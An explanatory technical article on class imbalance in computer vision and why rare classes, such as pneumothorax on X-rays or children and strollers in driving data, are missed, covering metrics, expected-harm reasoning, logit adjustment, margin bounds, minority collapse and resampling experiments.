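# Class imbalance in vision models and the safety of rare-case recognition

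## What class imbalance is and when it becomes a safety problem

Class imbalance means that some categories, or classes, in a dataset have far more training examples than others. In machine learning, engineers fit a model to examples labeled with the right answer, then run it on new cases. In computer vision, the examples are images and the answers are classes. A classifier assigns classes to a whole image (this chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung), while a detector also locates each object (there is a cyclist at this spot in the street). Some imbalance is normal because hospitals and test cars collect images of cases as they occur, and common cases occur more often. The safety worry is that a model trained on such data may do well on the common classes but badly on the rare ones, which can matter a great deal in medicine and driving.

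Class imbalance usually takes the form of a long-tailed distribution, in which a few "head" classes hold most of the examples and many "tail" classes hold few each. Researchers measure the skew with the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, gives a range from 10 to more than 1,000 for real-world datasets. Yuan's experiments use CIFAR-100-LT, a set of photographs in 100 classes with images deliberately removed to create imbalance. In its most skewed version, the largest class has 500 images and the smallest has 5, a ratio of 100.

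Researchers don't agree on how few examples make a class part of the tail. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) follows a common convention for image classification, in which head classes have more than 100 training images, medium classes have 20 to 100, and tail classes have fewer than 20. For driving data, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, put every class with fewer than 5,000 labelled instances in their lowest group. A tail class in one paper can therefore have hundreds of times as many examples as one in another.

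*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition with 142,928 chest X-rays for training and 30 labelled categories. It calls a disease common if it appears in more than 10% of cases, rare between 0.1% and 1%, and very rare below 0.1%. In a training set of that size, 0.1% is about 143 images.

nuScenes is a public driving dataset that two sensor-equipped cars recorded in Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report in *nuScenes* that the most common of its 23 object classes is about 10,000 times as common as the least common, compared with 36 times in KITTI, an older driving dataset. A data card titled *NuScenes Dataset* lists the number of labelled boxes per class: 493,322 for cars, 208,240 for adults, 2,066 for children, 1,072 for strollers, 503 for wheelchairs and 49 for ambulances.

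Even these counts overstate how many different examples of rare classes the dataset contains. Annotators drew a new box around the same object twice a second, in scenes lasting 20 seconds, so 49 boxes could come from as few as two appearances of an ambulance. Caesar and colleagues also chose scenes partly because they contained rare classes, so how often a class appears in the dataset is a poor guide to how often a car meets it on the road.

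### Three meanings of "rare case"

People use "rare case" for three different situations, and a test of one may reveal little about the others.

The simplest form of class imbalance is a labelled class with few examples, like the stroller in nuScenes. Developers can find such classes by counting labels before training, but evaluations may still not score them. The official nuScenes detection task covers 10 of the 23 classes and leaves out strollers, wheelchairs and ambulances. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that most papers using KITTI compared results only for cars at medium difficulty.

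A rare case can also be an unlabelled subgroup inside a common class. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the medical version of this problem hidden stratification, where the class average hides poor performance on the subgroup. Their best-known example is pneumothorax, air in the chest that collapses a lung. In the test set they examined, 80% of the X-rays with that label showed a chest drain, which is the treatment. The other 20% showed no drain, and detection matters most for those patients. A model that relies on the drain can score well on pneumothorax overall while doing worse on them.

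*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) describes the same problem in driving, with large vehicles inside the class "vehicle" as an example. Counting labels does not reveal the problem, because the subgroup has no label of its own. Sometimes the label exists but the benchmark discards it. The nuScenes annotators labeled children separately, but the standard benchmark merges them with adults, construction workers and police officers into the class "pedestrian". Children make up 0.9% of that class by the data card's counts, so a detector could miss every child and still find 99% of pedestrians.

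Some categories are absent from training altogether. Dong and colleagues withheld the labels for six findings, including goitre and scoliosis, and asked competitors to recognise them. An ordinary classifier has no output for a class outside its list, but a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, at least lets a user ask about a category by name. Categories absent from training are not necessarily rare in the world. Scoliosis appeared in 245 of the 305 images in one of the competition's two test sets for these findings.

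### Measuring performance on a rare class

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 10 show a rare disease. Before anyone looks at a scan, the chance that it shows the disease is 0.1%, which is called the class prior. One model never reports the disease and gives every scan the same score. A second model scores each scan separately, and when a technician sorts the scans from highest score to lowest, the ten diseased ones are at positions 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 40, 70, 100, 500 and 1,000. The hospital can run the second model with a strict threshold that flags the top 10 scans or a loose one that flags the top 100.

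| | Never reports the disease | Scoring model, strict threshold | Scoring model, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False alarms | 0 | 5 | 92 |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.90% | 99.06% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | 8% |
| Balanced error | 50% | 25.0% | 10.5% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average precision | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

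Accuracy is the share of all scans the model gets right. It doesn't distinguish the useless model from one that finds half the patients, and it is lowest at the setting that finds the most patients. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases the model detects. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Moving the threshold to raise one of these lowers the other.

Balanced error is the mean of the error rates of the individual classes. With $L$ classes it is

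$$\text{balanced error} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{y=1}^{L} P(\text{model is wrong} \mid \text{true class is } y).$$

At the loose threshold, the model is wrong on 20% of diseased scans and 0.9% of healthy ones, so the mean of the two error rates is 10.5%. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021) use this mean in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* because a model that always picks the majority class gets a low ordinary error rate.

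AUROC and average precision describe the ranking, so they do not change with the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores above a randomly chosen healthy one. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity. In the table, it is the mean of the precision values at the ten diseased scans' positions (1/2, 2/4 and so on down to 10/1,000). The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. The diseased scan in position 100 has 92 healthy scans above it, which is under 1% of all the healthy scans and barely lowers the AUROC, but a radiologist working down the list would still have to dismiss all 92. Dong and colleagues warn that AUROC can mislead for this reason, and rank competitors by mAP, the mean of average precision over the classes.

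A detector can have an average precision of zero on nuScenes for a class it sometimes detects. Caesar and colleagues ignore any setting where sensitivity or precision falls below 10%, and score a class at zero if no setting reaches 10% on both.

Some real models behave like the one in the table's first column. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five openly available models on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Two of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, output "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and all 432 without, a balanced error of 50%. HuatuoGPT-Vision still detected 64% of cases of another finding, infiltration. Because half the test images were positive, plain accuracy on pneumothorax was also 50%, which revealed the problem. In a clinic where one X-ray in a hundred showed a pneumothorax,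 always answering "no" would be 99% accurate. Kale and Bajwa did not vary the training data, so their result doesn't show whether scarce examples caused the failure.

### From misses to expected harm

None of these metrics measures safety. Balanced error gives the same weight to a class whose misses are trivial and a class whose misses kill. Average precision takes no account of what the rest of a car or hospital does after the model fails. A rough test of whether misses matter multiplies four quantities:

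**expected harm = exposure × miss rate × chance that no backstop catches the miss × severity**

Exposure is how many times the system encounters the case over some period. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity. A backstop is anything that can catch a miss before it causes harm, such as a second sensor, a cautious planner or a human reader. Severity is the average damage from a miss that no backstop catches.

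Suppose a fleet of cars encounters one kind of object 1,000,000 times a year and misses it 0.01% of the time, which makes 100 misses. It encounters another kind only 1,000 times a year but misses it 20% of the time, which makes 200. If other safeguards catch the same share of misses for both and the remaining misses are equally severe, the rare object accounts for two thirds of the harm despite being a thousandth as common. This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If the rare object's miss rate were halved, the two would cause equal harm. If the miss rates stayed at their original values but other sensors caught 90% of the misses on the rare object and only half of those on the common one, 20 uncaught misses would remain for the rare object and 50 for the common one, so the common object would cause more harm.

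However, rare cases may well be more severe. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite the rough medical truism that serious diseases are less common than mild ones. If that holds, missing a case from a rare class does more harm than the average miss.

The backstop term is probably the hardest to estimate. Ma and colleagues, who build detectors for rare road objects, say that an autonomous vehicle's safety also depends on tracking, forecasting and planning. They also argue that mistaking a child for an adult is better than not detecting the child, since the car still registers a person. One nuScenes metric is meant to capture part of this. Fong and colleagues explain that it compares the plans that planning software makes from a detector's output and from human labels, and that a perfect detector scores zero. A miss that leaves the plan unchanged does not worsen the score.

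The formula requires the chance that the backstop fails *given that the model has missed the case*. That can be much higher than the backstop's ordinary failure rate, because the same case may be hard for both. Ma and colleagues note that children and strollers are small and return few points to a lidar, the laser scanner that many test vehicles carry alongside their cameras. A human reader can also be a weak backstop if the model's wrong answer is persuasive. In Kale and Bajwa's test, the two failing models described the lungs as fully expanded, in fluent anatomical language. A clinician cannot tell such an answer from a correct negative by reading it.

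The formula also leaves out false alarms, which cause their own harm through needless braking or follow-up scans. A model that flagged everything would have a miss rate of zero.

### Why rare cases are hard to test

A model that handles every rare case in a test correctly may still have a high true miss rate. If it misses a fraction $p$ of cases, it has probability $(1-p)^n$ of handling $n$ independent cases without a miss. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about $3/n$ when a test of $n$ independent cases produces no misses. Drug researchers use the rule for side effects not observed in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

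If a model misses none of 30 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). To support the 0.01% miss rate of the common object above, a tester would need 30,000 encounters without a miss. To show that a model misses less than 1% of cases of a disease present in 0.1% of scans, a hospital would need 300 diseased scans without a miss, which would mean collecting about 300,000 scans.

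The relevant sample size is that of the subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, applies the rule separately to groups by age and sex, and the same logic holds for children among pedestrians. Some rare-case samples are very small; one test set that Dong and colleagues used contains three cases of infarction and one of osteopenia. Identifying all three infarctions correctly would still be compatible with a miss rate of 63%.

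The independence of test cases also matters. Forty boxes around one ambulance as it drives past are closer to one trial than to forty. Testers can seek out extra rare cases. Dong and colleagues did so, but caution that their screening may have kept the more obvious examples, which a model could find easier than the cases a clinic sees. Failures also have to be detected to be counted, and a missed tumour is not recorded until someone else finds it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* interprets a count of zero only after considering how thoroughly the study looked for harm.

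Showing that a model is bad takes far fewer cases. Kale and Bajwa's two failing models detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, so by the same rule their sensitivity on X-rays of that kind is below about 0.7%.

### Four claims

The argument that class imbalance endangers people combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Cause: skewed training data make models miss rare classes. A low score on a tail class does not establish this, since rare things may also be small or hard to tell apart. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) cites earlier findings that accuracy does not strictly follow class size and that some tail classes beat head classes.
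2. Persistence: current models still miss rare classes, despite larger training sets and methods designed to correct the skew.
3. Deployment: the misses occur in products that hospitals and drivers use. A research detector on a public benchmark may differ a good deal from the system in a car.
4. Harm: the misses get past the backstops and injure people, or delay treatment they needed.

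## Theory: why skewed training data lead to missed rare classes

Skewed training data make a model miss rare classes for two reasons. The model learns that a class is rare, so it needs stronger evidence before it outputs that class. It also has few examples from which to learn what the class looks like. Engineers can correct the first problem after training by changing how they turn the model's scores into decisions. The second is harder to fix because it requires more images or a better way of learning from the few there are.

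Class imbalance and a shortage of examples usually occur together, but they don't have to. A dataset whose classes ranged from 500,000 images down to 5,000 would be as skewed as Yuan's most extreme one, which ranges from 500 down to 5, but it would give a model far more to learn from. Ling and Sheng (2008) also treat these as separate problems in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

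### How the class prior enters the output

For an image $x$, a classifier computes a raw score for each class $y$, the logit $f_y(x)$. It then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}.$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for an image $x$ with correct class $y$ is $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The loss is low when this probability is high.

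Suppose 99% of images belong to a common class and 1% to a rare one, and a certain appearance is 20 times as likely in the rare class. Out of every 119 training images with that appearance, about 99 will be common and 20 rare. The images look alike, so the model must give them all the same probability $p$ of being rare. Their total loss is $-20\log p - 99\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 20/119$, or about 0.17. The model therefore labels these images "common", even though their appearance is strong evidence for the rare class.

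Bayes' rule gives the general form:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the outputs of a classifier trained with cross-entropy approach $P(y \mid x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)/P(x)$, where $P(x \mid y)$ is how likely image $x$ is within class $y$, $P(y)$ is the class prior, and $P(x)$ is the same for every class. If a common class outnumbers a rare one 99 to 1 in the training data, the model outputs the rare class only when the image is more than 99 times as likely within the rare class as within the common one.

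If both kinds of error are equally serious, "common" is the right answer, because it is wrong on 20 of the 119 images and "rare" would be wrong on 99. Ling and Sheng point out that predicting the majority class for every case is often correct on very imbalanced data, provided that the goal is accuracy and the class mix is the same in use as in training. They consider imbalance a problem only when one of those conditions fails. In medicine and driving, the goal is usually not accuracy alone, since a missed tumour, for example, does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

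### Logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues remove the prior by subtracting its logarithm from each logit. The adjusted model outputs the class with the highest value of

$$f_y(x) - \log P(y).$$

In the example, the rare class's logit is 1.6 below the common class's, since $\ln(20/99) \approx -1.6$. Subtracting the log priors from the logits raises the rare class by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ relative to the common one, which puts it 3.0 ahead. The probability of "rare" becomes $20/21$, about 0.95.

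This adjustment minimises balanced error, the mean of the per-class error rates. Because the common class has 99 times as many images, each error on a rare image adds 99 times as much to that mean as an error on a common one. Labelling all 119 images "common" therefore gives 20 errors that each count 99 times, a total of 1,980, while labelling them all "rare" gives 99 errors that each count once, a total of 99. In general, choosing the class with the highest $P(x \mid y)$ minimises balanced error. By Bayes' rule, this is the class with the highest $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, and taking logarithms turns the division into the subtraction above.

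Menon and colleagues also give a training version, which adds the log priors to the logits inside the loss and leaves them out when the model makes predictions. They prove that this loss is Fisher consistent for balanced error, which means that minimising it with unlimited data also minimises balanced error. Because the guarantee assumes unlimited data, it does not extend to a class with five images.

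Some other corrections for the prior are less reliable. Dividing each class's score by a positive number that is larger for common classes cannot put the rare class first if its score is negative and another class's score is positive. Menon and colleagues explain that weighting each image's loss by the inverse of its class prior has little effect when a network can fit its training set perfectly, because a solution with zero loss on every image still has zero loss after weighting.

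Engineers can also rebalance the training data by duplicating rare examples or discarding common ones. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* cites a 2003 experiment by Maloof in which rebalancing gave almost the same results as moving the decision threshold. Elkan (2001) argued in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners, and recommended training on the original data and basing decisions on the predicted probabilities. Neither work tested modern neural networks.

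Logit adjustment requires an estimate of the prior the model has learned, which may differ from the class frequencies. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, estimated it by averaging a trained model's predicted probabilities over its training images. On a version of CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200, the model was biased towards the head classes even more than their frequencies implied. Subtracting the log frequencies would not remove all of that bias, so Bhat and colleagues subtract the log of the estimated prior instead. Menon and colleagues allow for inaccurate probabilities by multiplying the log prior by a constant tuned on held-out data.

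### Setting the threshold by cost

Balanced error implicitly gives misses and false alarms different weights. In the example, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, only because the common class is 99 times as frequent. If engineers collected twice as many images of cars, a missed stroller would count twice as much relative to a false alarm, though the danger to the child would be the same. For safety, it makes more sense to choose directly how much each error counts.

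Let $p$ be the probability that a case is positive, meaning that it belongs to the rare class. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)$ times the cost of a false alarm. Not flagging it has an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when $p$ is above the threshold

$$t = \frac{\text{false-alarm cost}}{\text{false-alarm cost} + \text{miss cost}}.$$

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an image as rare is 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and the image with a 0.17 probability of being rare is well above it. Flagging that image is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm ($99/20 = 4.95$). The image's probability hasn't changed and "common" is still more likely, but as Elkan points out, acting as if one class is true can be optimal even when another is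 more probable.

The threshold only works if the probabilities are right for the place where the model is used. Elkan proved how to correct them when the share of positive cases changes. In terms of odds, which are $p/(1-p)$, the correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{prior odds in use}}{\text{prior odds in training}}.$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy scans gives a new scan a 0.95 probability of disease, or odds of about 20 to 1. In a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are about 20 to 999, a probability of 2% rather than 95%. If missing a case is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, however, 2% is still enough to flag the scan.

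Lower thresholds lead to many false alarms when the disease is rare. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unflagged. In 100,000 scans at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are true. For half of the alarms to be true at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

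The model may still be worth using. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 100, flagging nothing does 10,000 units of harm (100 misses), while using the model does 5,995 (10 misses and 4,995 false alarms). If a miss counts as 50, the model does 5,495 units of harm and flagging nothing does 5,000, so the clinic would do better without the model. The two options do equal harm when a miss counts as 55.5 units, which is the number of false alarms per true alarm.

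This comparison assumes that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, which may be optimistic. A radiologist who dismisses 55 false alarms for every true one might start dismissing the true ones too, and the effective sensitivity would drop below 90%. A car that brakes for 55 nonexistent objects for every real one would endanger the drivers behind it.

### What moving the threshold cannot repair

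In a two-class problem, logit adjustment adds the same constant to every image's score for the rare class relative to the common one, so the images stay in the same order. The ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, depends only on that order. Logit adjustment therefore changes neither the curve nor the area under it (AUROC). It selects a different point on the curve, but improving the curve requires scores that rank the images better.

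In the previous section's ranked list of scans, the last diseased scan ranked 1,000th, so a technician could find it only by also flagging 990 healthy scans. Changing the threshold or the prior would not move that scan up the list.

With three or more classes, subtracting a different constant from each logit can change how images rank by their probability for a given class. But the correction uses only the logits the model already computes. If the model never learned to distinguish a stroller from a shopping trolley, the logits don't contain that information.

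### Few examples and the margin

Five training images of a class show only a little of how the class varies. A model can fit all five perfectly and still place its decision boundary so close to them that a new image, taken from another angle or in other light, falls on the wrong side. With 500 images, a new one is more likely to resemble something in the training set.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, made this argument quantitative. The margin of a training image is its logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class. The margin of class $j$, written $\gamma_j$, is the smallest margin among its training images. Cao and colleagues assume that the model classifies every training image correctly, so all margins are positive. They then prove that, with high probability, the error rate on new images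 of class $j$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_j}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n_j}} + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n_j}},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of training images in the class, $n$ is the number in all classes, and $C$ measures how complex the model is. If two classes have equal margins, the bound for the class with 5 images is ten times the bound for the class with 500.

A larger margin for the rare class partly makes up for its small sample. In a two-class problem, shifting the boundary away from the rare class increases its margin and reduces the other class's margin by the same amount. Leaving out the smaller term and the common factor $C$, the best boundary minimises

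$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

with $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ held constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\gamma_j \propto n_j^{-1/4}$. For classes with 500 and 5 images, the rare class should have a margin about 3.2 times as large as the common one.

With these sample sizes, shifting the boundary lowers the sum of the formula's two terms by about 21% compared with equal margins. The rare class's term falls from ten times the common class's term to 3.2 times. The remaining gap comes from the sample sizes, and moving the boundary further to close it would raise the sum.

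These figures are an upper bound, and actual error rates could be much lower. Cao and colleagues say that the bound may not be tight, and that a sharper analysis could change the exponent from $-1/4$ to $-1/3$. Menon and colleagues object that the margin loss built on this result is not consistent for balanced error, even with two classes, because each margin depends only on the size of the correct class and not on the size of the competing class. The criticism is fair when data are plentiful, but consistency is a guarantee about unlimited data, and it is less clear that it should decide between the methods for a class with five images.

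### Minority collapse

Skew can also damage what the model learns about rare classes, even if the number of rare examples stays the same. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) identified one form of this damage, which they call minority collapse, in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*.

The last layer of a network holds one vector of weights for each class. The earlier layers turn an image into a vector of features, and the logit for a class is the dot product of the feature vector and that class's weight vector. Whole networks are too complicated to analyse exactly, so Fang and colleagues study a simplified model that keeps the last layer and treats each training image's features as free variables. The model limits the total size of the features and of the class vectors, in place of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

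If all classes have the same number of examples, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible, with equal angles between every pair. Fang and colleagues consider several majority classes of equal size and several smaller minority classes, also of equal size. As the imbalance ratio grows, the majority classes dominate the loss, so the best solution separates their vectors more widely and moves the minority vectors closer together. Above a certain ratio, the minority vectors coincide, and the model gives all minority classes the same probability on any given image.

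Logit adjustment cannot undo a complete collapse. When the minority classes are equally common, it subtracts the same amount from each of their logits, so they remain tied. It can change a prediction from a common class to a rare one, but the choice among the rare classes is still a guess.

Fang and colleagues proved that the minority vectors converge as the ratio goes to infinity, but the evidence that they become exactly equal at some finite ratio is numerical. Their numerical solutions showed a sharp transition, and so did real networks of two standard types, VGG and ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing in ten classes) with three, five or seven majority classes. In these networks, the angles between the minority vectors shrank to zero once the ratio was large enough. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with seven majority classes, the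 simplified model accurately predicted the transition point.

Another experiment by Fang and colleagues helps separate the effect of skew from that of scarcity, by showing that more data on common cases can make a model worse on rare ones. They kept each minority class at five or six images and added images only to the majority classes. When each majority class had 1,000 times as many images as each minority class, the networks did worse on test images from the minority classes. With seven majority classes of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and three minority classes of five, the minority classes make up 15 of 35,015 training images, or 0.04%.

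Full collapse is an extreme case, and developers can detect it because a collapsed model cannot separate the minority classes even on its training images, so its training error stays above zero. Cao and colleagues' bound doesn't apply to such a model, since it requires every training image to be classified correctly. The transition to collapse occurs at a lower imbalance ratio when the limits on the weights and features are tighter, which corresponds to stronger weight decay. Below the transition, the minority vectors are still closer together than the majority ones, so Fang and colleagues expect unreliable predictions there too.

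Collapse requires at least two rare classes, so it can't explain why a model with only the outputs "disease" and "healthy" misses the disease. It is more relevant to a chest X-ray model with a dozen rare findings, or a car's detector with separate classes for strollers and wheelchairs. Confusing a stroller with a wheelchair may be fairly harmless if the car avoids both, but confusing two rare diseases may cause harm if they need different treatments.

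### Rare subpopulations and memorisation

The rare cases so far have had their own labels, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theory that also covers rare kinds of case within a class. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The model has little chance of correctly labelling examples from a subpopulation until it has seen at least one of them in training.

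In a long-tailed dataset, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these are outliers so rare that the model will probably never encounter them again. Others make up roughly one case in $n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and will recur in use. A single example isn't enough to determine which kind it came from, so to get the recurring ones right, the model has to fit all the single examples, including the outliers.

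Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. A typical photograph of a car scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it from the other car photographs. A high score means that the model can label the example correctly only because it was in the training set.

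The cost of failing to fit these examples is

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{single examples not fitted}),$$

where both sides are averages over many possible datasets and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation given that it appeared once in training. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each one that the model doesn't fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error, so leaving all of them unfitted would add about 8 percentage points. With ten equally likely labels, guessing gets a tenth of them right, which brings the excess to about 7 points. The best possible error in this setting is about 15%, because many subpopulations in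 use never appeared in training at all.

Model compression shrinks a network so that it can run on smaller hardware. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model, which makes it attractive for medical data. Both limit memorisation by restricting a model's ability to fit single examples, and Feldman shows that this can reduce accuracy more for smaller groups.

In one of his calculations, 50,000 training examples come from a large group and 10,000 from a small one. Each group has 5,000 subpopulations and ten possible labels, and seeing an example can raise the chance of labelling it correctly by at most 50 percentage points. This limit raises the error from its best possible value of 1.8% to 3.3% for the large group, and from 11.3% to 14.8% for the small one. The small group's increase is larger in percentage points (3.5 against 1.5), but the large group's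 is larger relative to its best possible error. The percentage-point increases are the relevant ones for counting additional misses per thousand cases.

Experimental results are in the direction this theory predicts. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, but on the easier task of handwritten digits only from 99.2% to 98%. He also cites work by Hooker and colleagues in which compressing networks increased error most on atypical examples. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory more directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). According to Feldman's summary, removing memorised examples from the training set lowered accuracy significantly. They also found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the model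 much less accurate on the test image.

A developer who compresses a model and then checks only its average accuracy could miss this effect. If the affected cases form an unlabelled subgroup, per-class accuracy might not reveal it either. Logit adjustment cannot correct for such a subgroup, because it needs a label and a prior for each group.

### Assumptions about use, and the limits on claims about harm

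The prior correction and the margin bound both require each class to look the same in training and in use, so $P(y)$ may change but $P(x \mid y)$ may not. Elkan states this as a condition of his theorem, Cao and colleagues include it in their set-up, and Bhat and colleagues describe it as generally safe to assume. It holds by construction for benchmarks that researchers make by deleting images at random from a balanced dataset, but it is not guaranteed for images from hospitals or roads.

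Suppose a hospital trains a model on X-rays like those in the previous section, where 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a chest drain, and uses it on new patients who don't have a drain yet. Among pneumothorax patients, X-rays without a drain are then five times as common in use as in training (100% instead of 20%), so the model understates the evidence for pneumothorax by a factor of five. Consider an image that is really 4 times as likely with pneumothorax as without it. With prior odds of 99 to 1 against pneumothorax, the true probability is 3.9%, well above the 1% threshold for a miss cost of 100. The model treats the image as only 0.8 times as likely, computes a probability of 0.8%, and doesn't flag the patient. Using the correct prior doesn't prevent this miss, because the error is in $P(x \mid y)$.

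Feldman's calculations depend on a different assumption, that a model cannot infer the label of a subpopulation it has never seen. This makes the labels as hard to predict as possible. A network that has learned from billions of other images might recognise a wheelchair from very few labelled examples, or none. The excess errors above are therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not a prediction of how a current model will perform.

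These results don't give the miss rate of a particular product, or account for how often the rare case comes up in use or whether another safeguard would catch a miss. They also depend on a prior judgment of how harmful a miss is. Ling and Sheng's version of the threshold assumes that missing any case in a class is equally harmful, so a small, stable pneumothorax counts as much as one that is about to stop the heart. The 1% threshold assumes that a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss were only 10 times as harmful, the threshold would be 9%, and even a model that estimated probabilities correctly would not flag the image with the 3.9% probability.

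## Controlled experiments with artificially skewed training sets

To find out whether skewed data cause misses, researchers take a dataset with equal numbers of images in every class, delete images to create the skew they want, train a model on the rest and test it on a balanced set. Because the researchers choose which classes become rare, they can attribute a class's lower score to the deletion of its images. Studies of naturally collected data can't show this, since a rare class may also be harder to recognise.

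CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images for each of its 100 classes, and every image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high. To make CIFAR-100-LT, Yuan follows the usual recipe of numbering the classes and keeping

$$n_k = 500 \times \rho^{-(k-1)/99}$$

images of class $k$, where $\rho$ is the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of 100, only 10,847 of the 50,000 training images remain and the median class has 50. Networks learn from small random batches, and with Yuan's batches of 128 images the rarest class is absent from about 94% of them. ImageNet-LT applies the same idea to 1,000 classes of larger photographs, with 5 to 1,280 images each, and Places-LT to 365 kinds of scene, with 5 to 4,980. Because every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy on these benchmarks is 100% minus the balanced error.

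### Early experiments on resampling and the final layer

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, trained 22,500 networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), 640 on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. In their most skewed ImageNet experiment, 900 of the 1,000 classes had 10 images each and the rest had 1,000 each. Average AUROC fell from 0.995 with the original dataset to about 0.90. Skew reduced performance more on harder tasks, and the same drop required roughly 100 times as much skew on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

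Deleting images also makes the dataset smaller, so some of this drop could come from having less data overall. The best evidence that the skew itself did harm comes from oversampling, which duplicates images of rare classes until all classes are the same size. Oversampling improved AUROC in almost all of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, even though it added no new images. The experiment by Fang and colleagues also supports this conclusion, because extra images of common classes made networks worse on rare ones. Oversampling did not restore the performance of the full dataset, which suggests that scarcity did harm too. Undersampling, which discards images of common classes, was often worse than doing nothing.

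Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, asked which part of the network the skew damages. They trained a network normally on ImageNet-LT, froze the layers that compute image features, and retrained only the final layer, sampling all classes equally. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the usual cutoffs of 100 images for head classes and 20 for tail classes.

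| Training on ImageNet-LT | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling throughout | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, then only final layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

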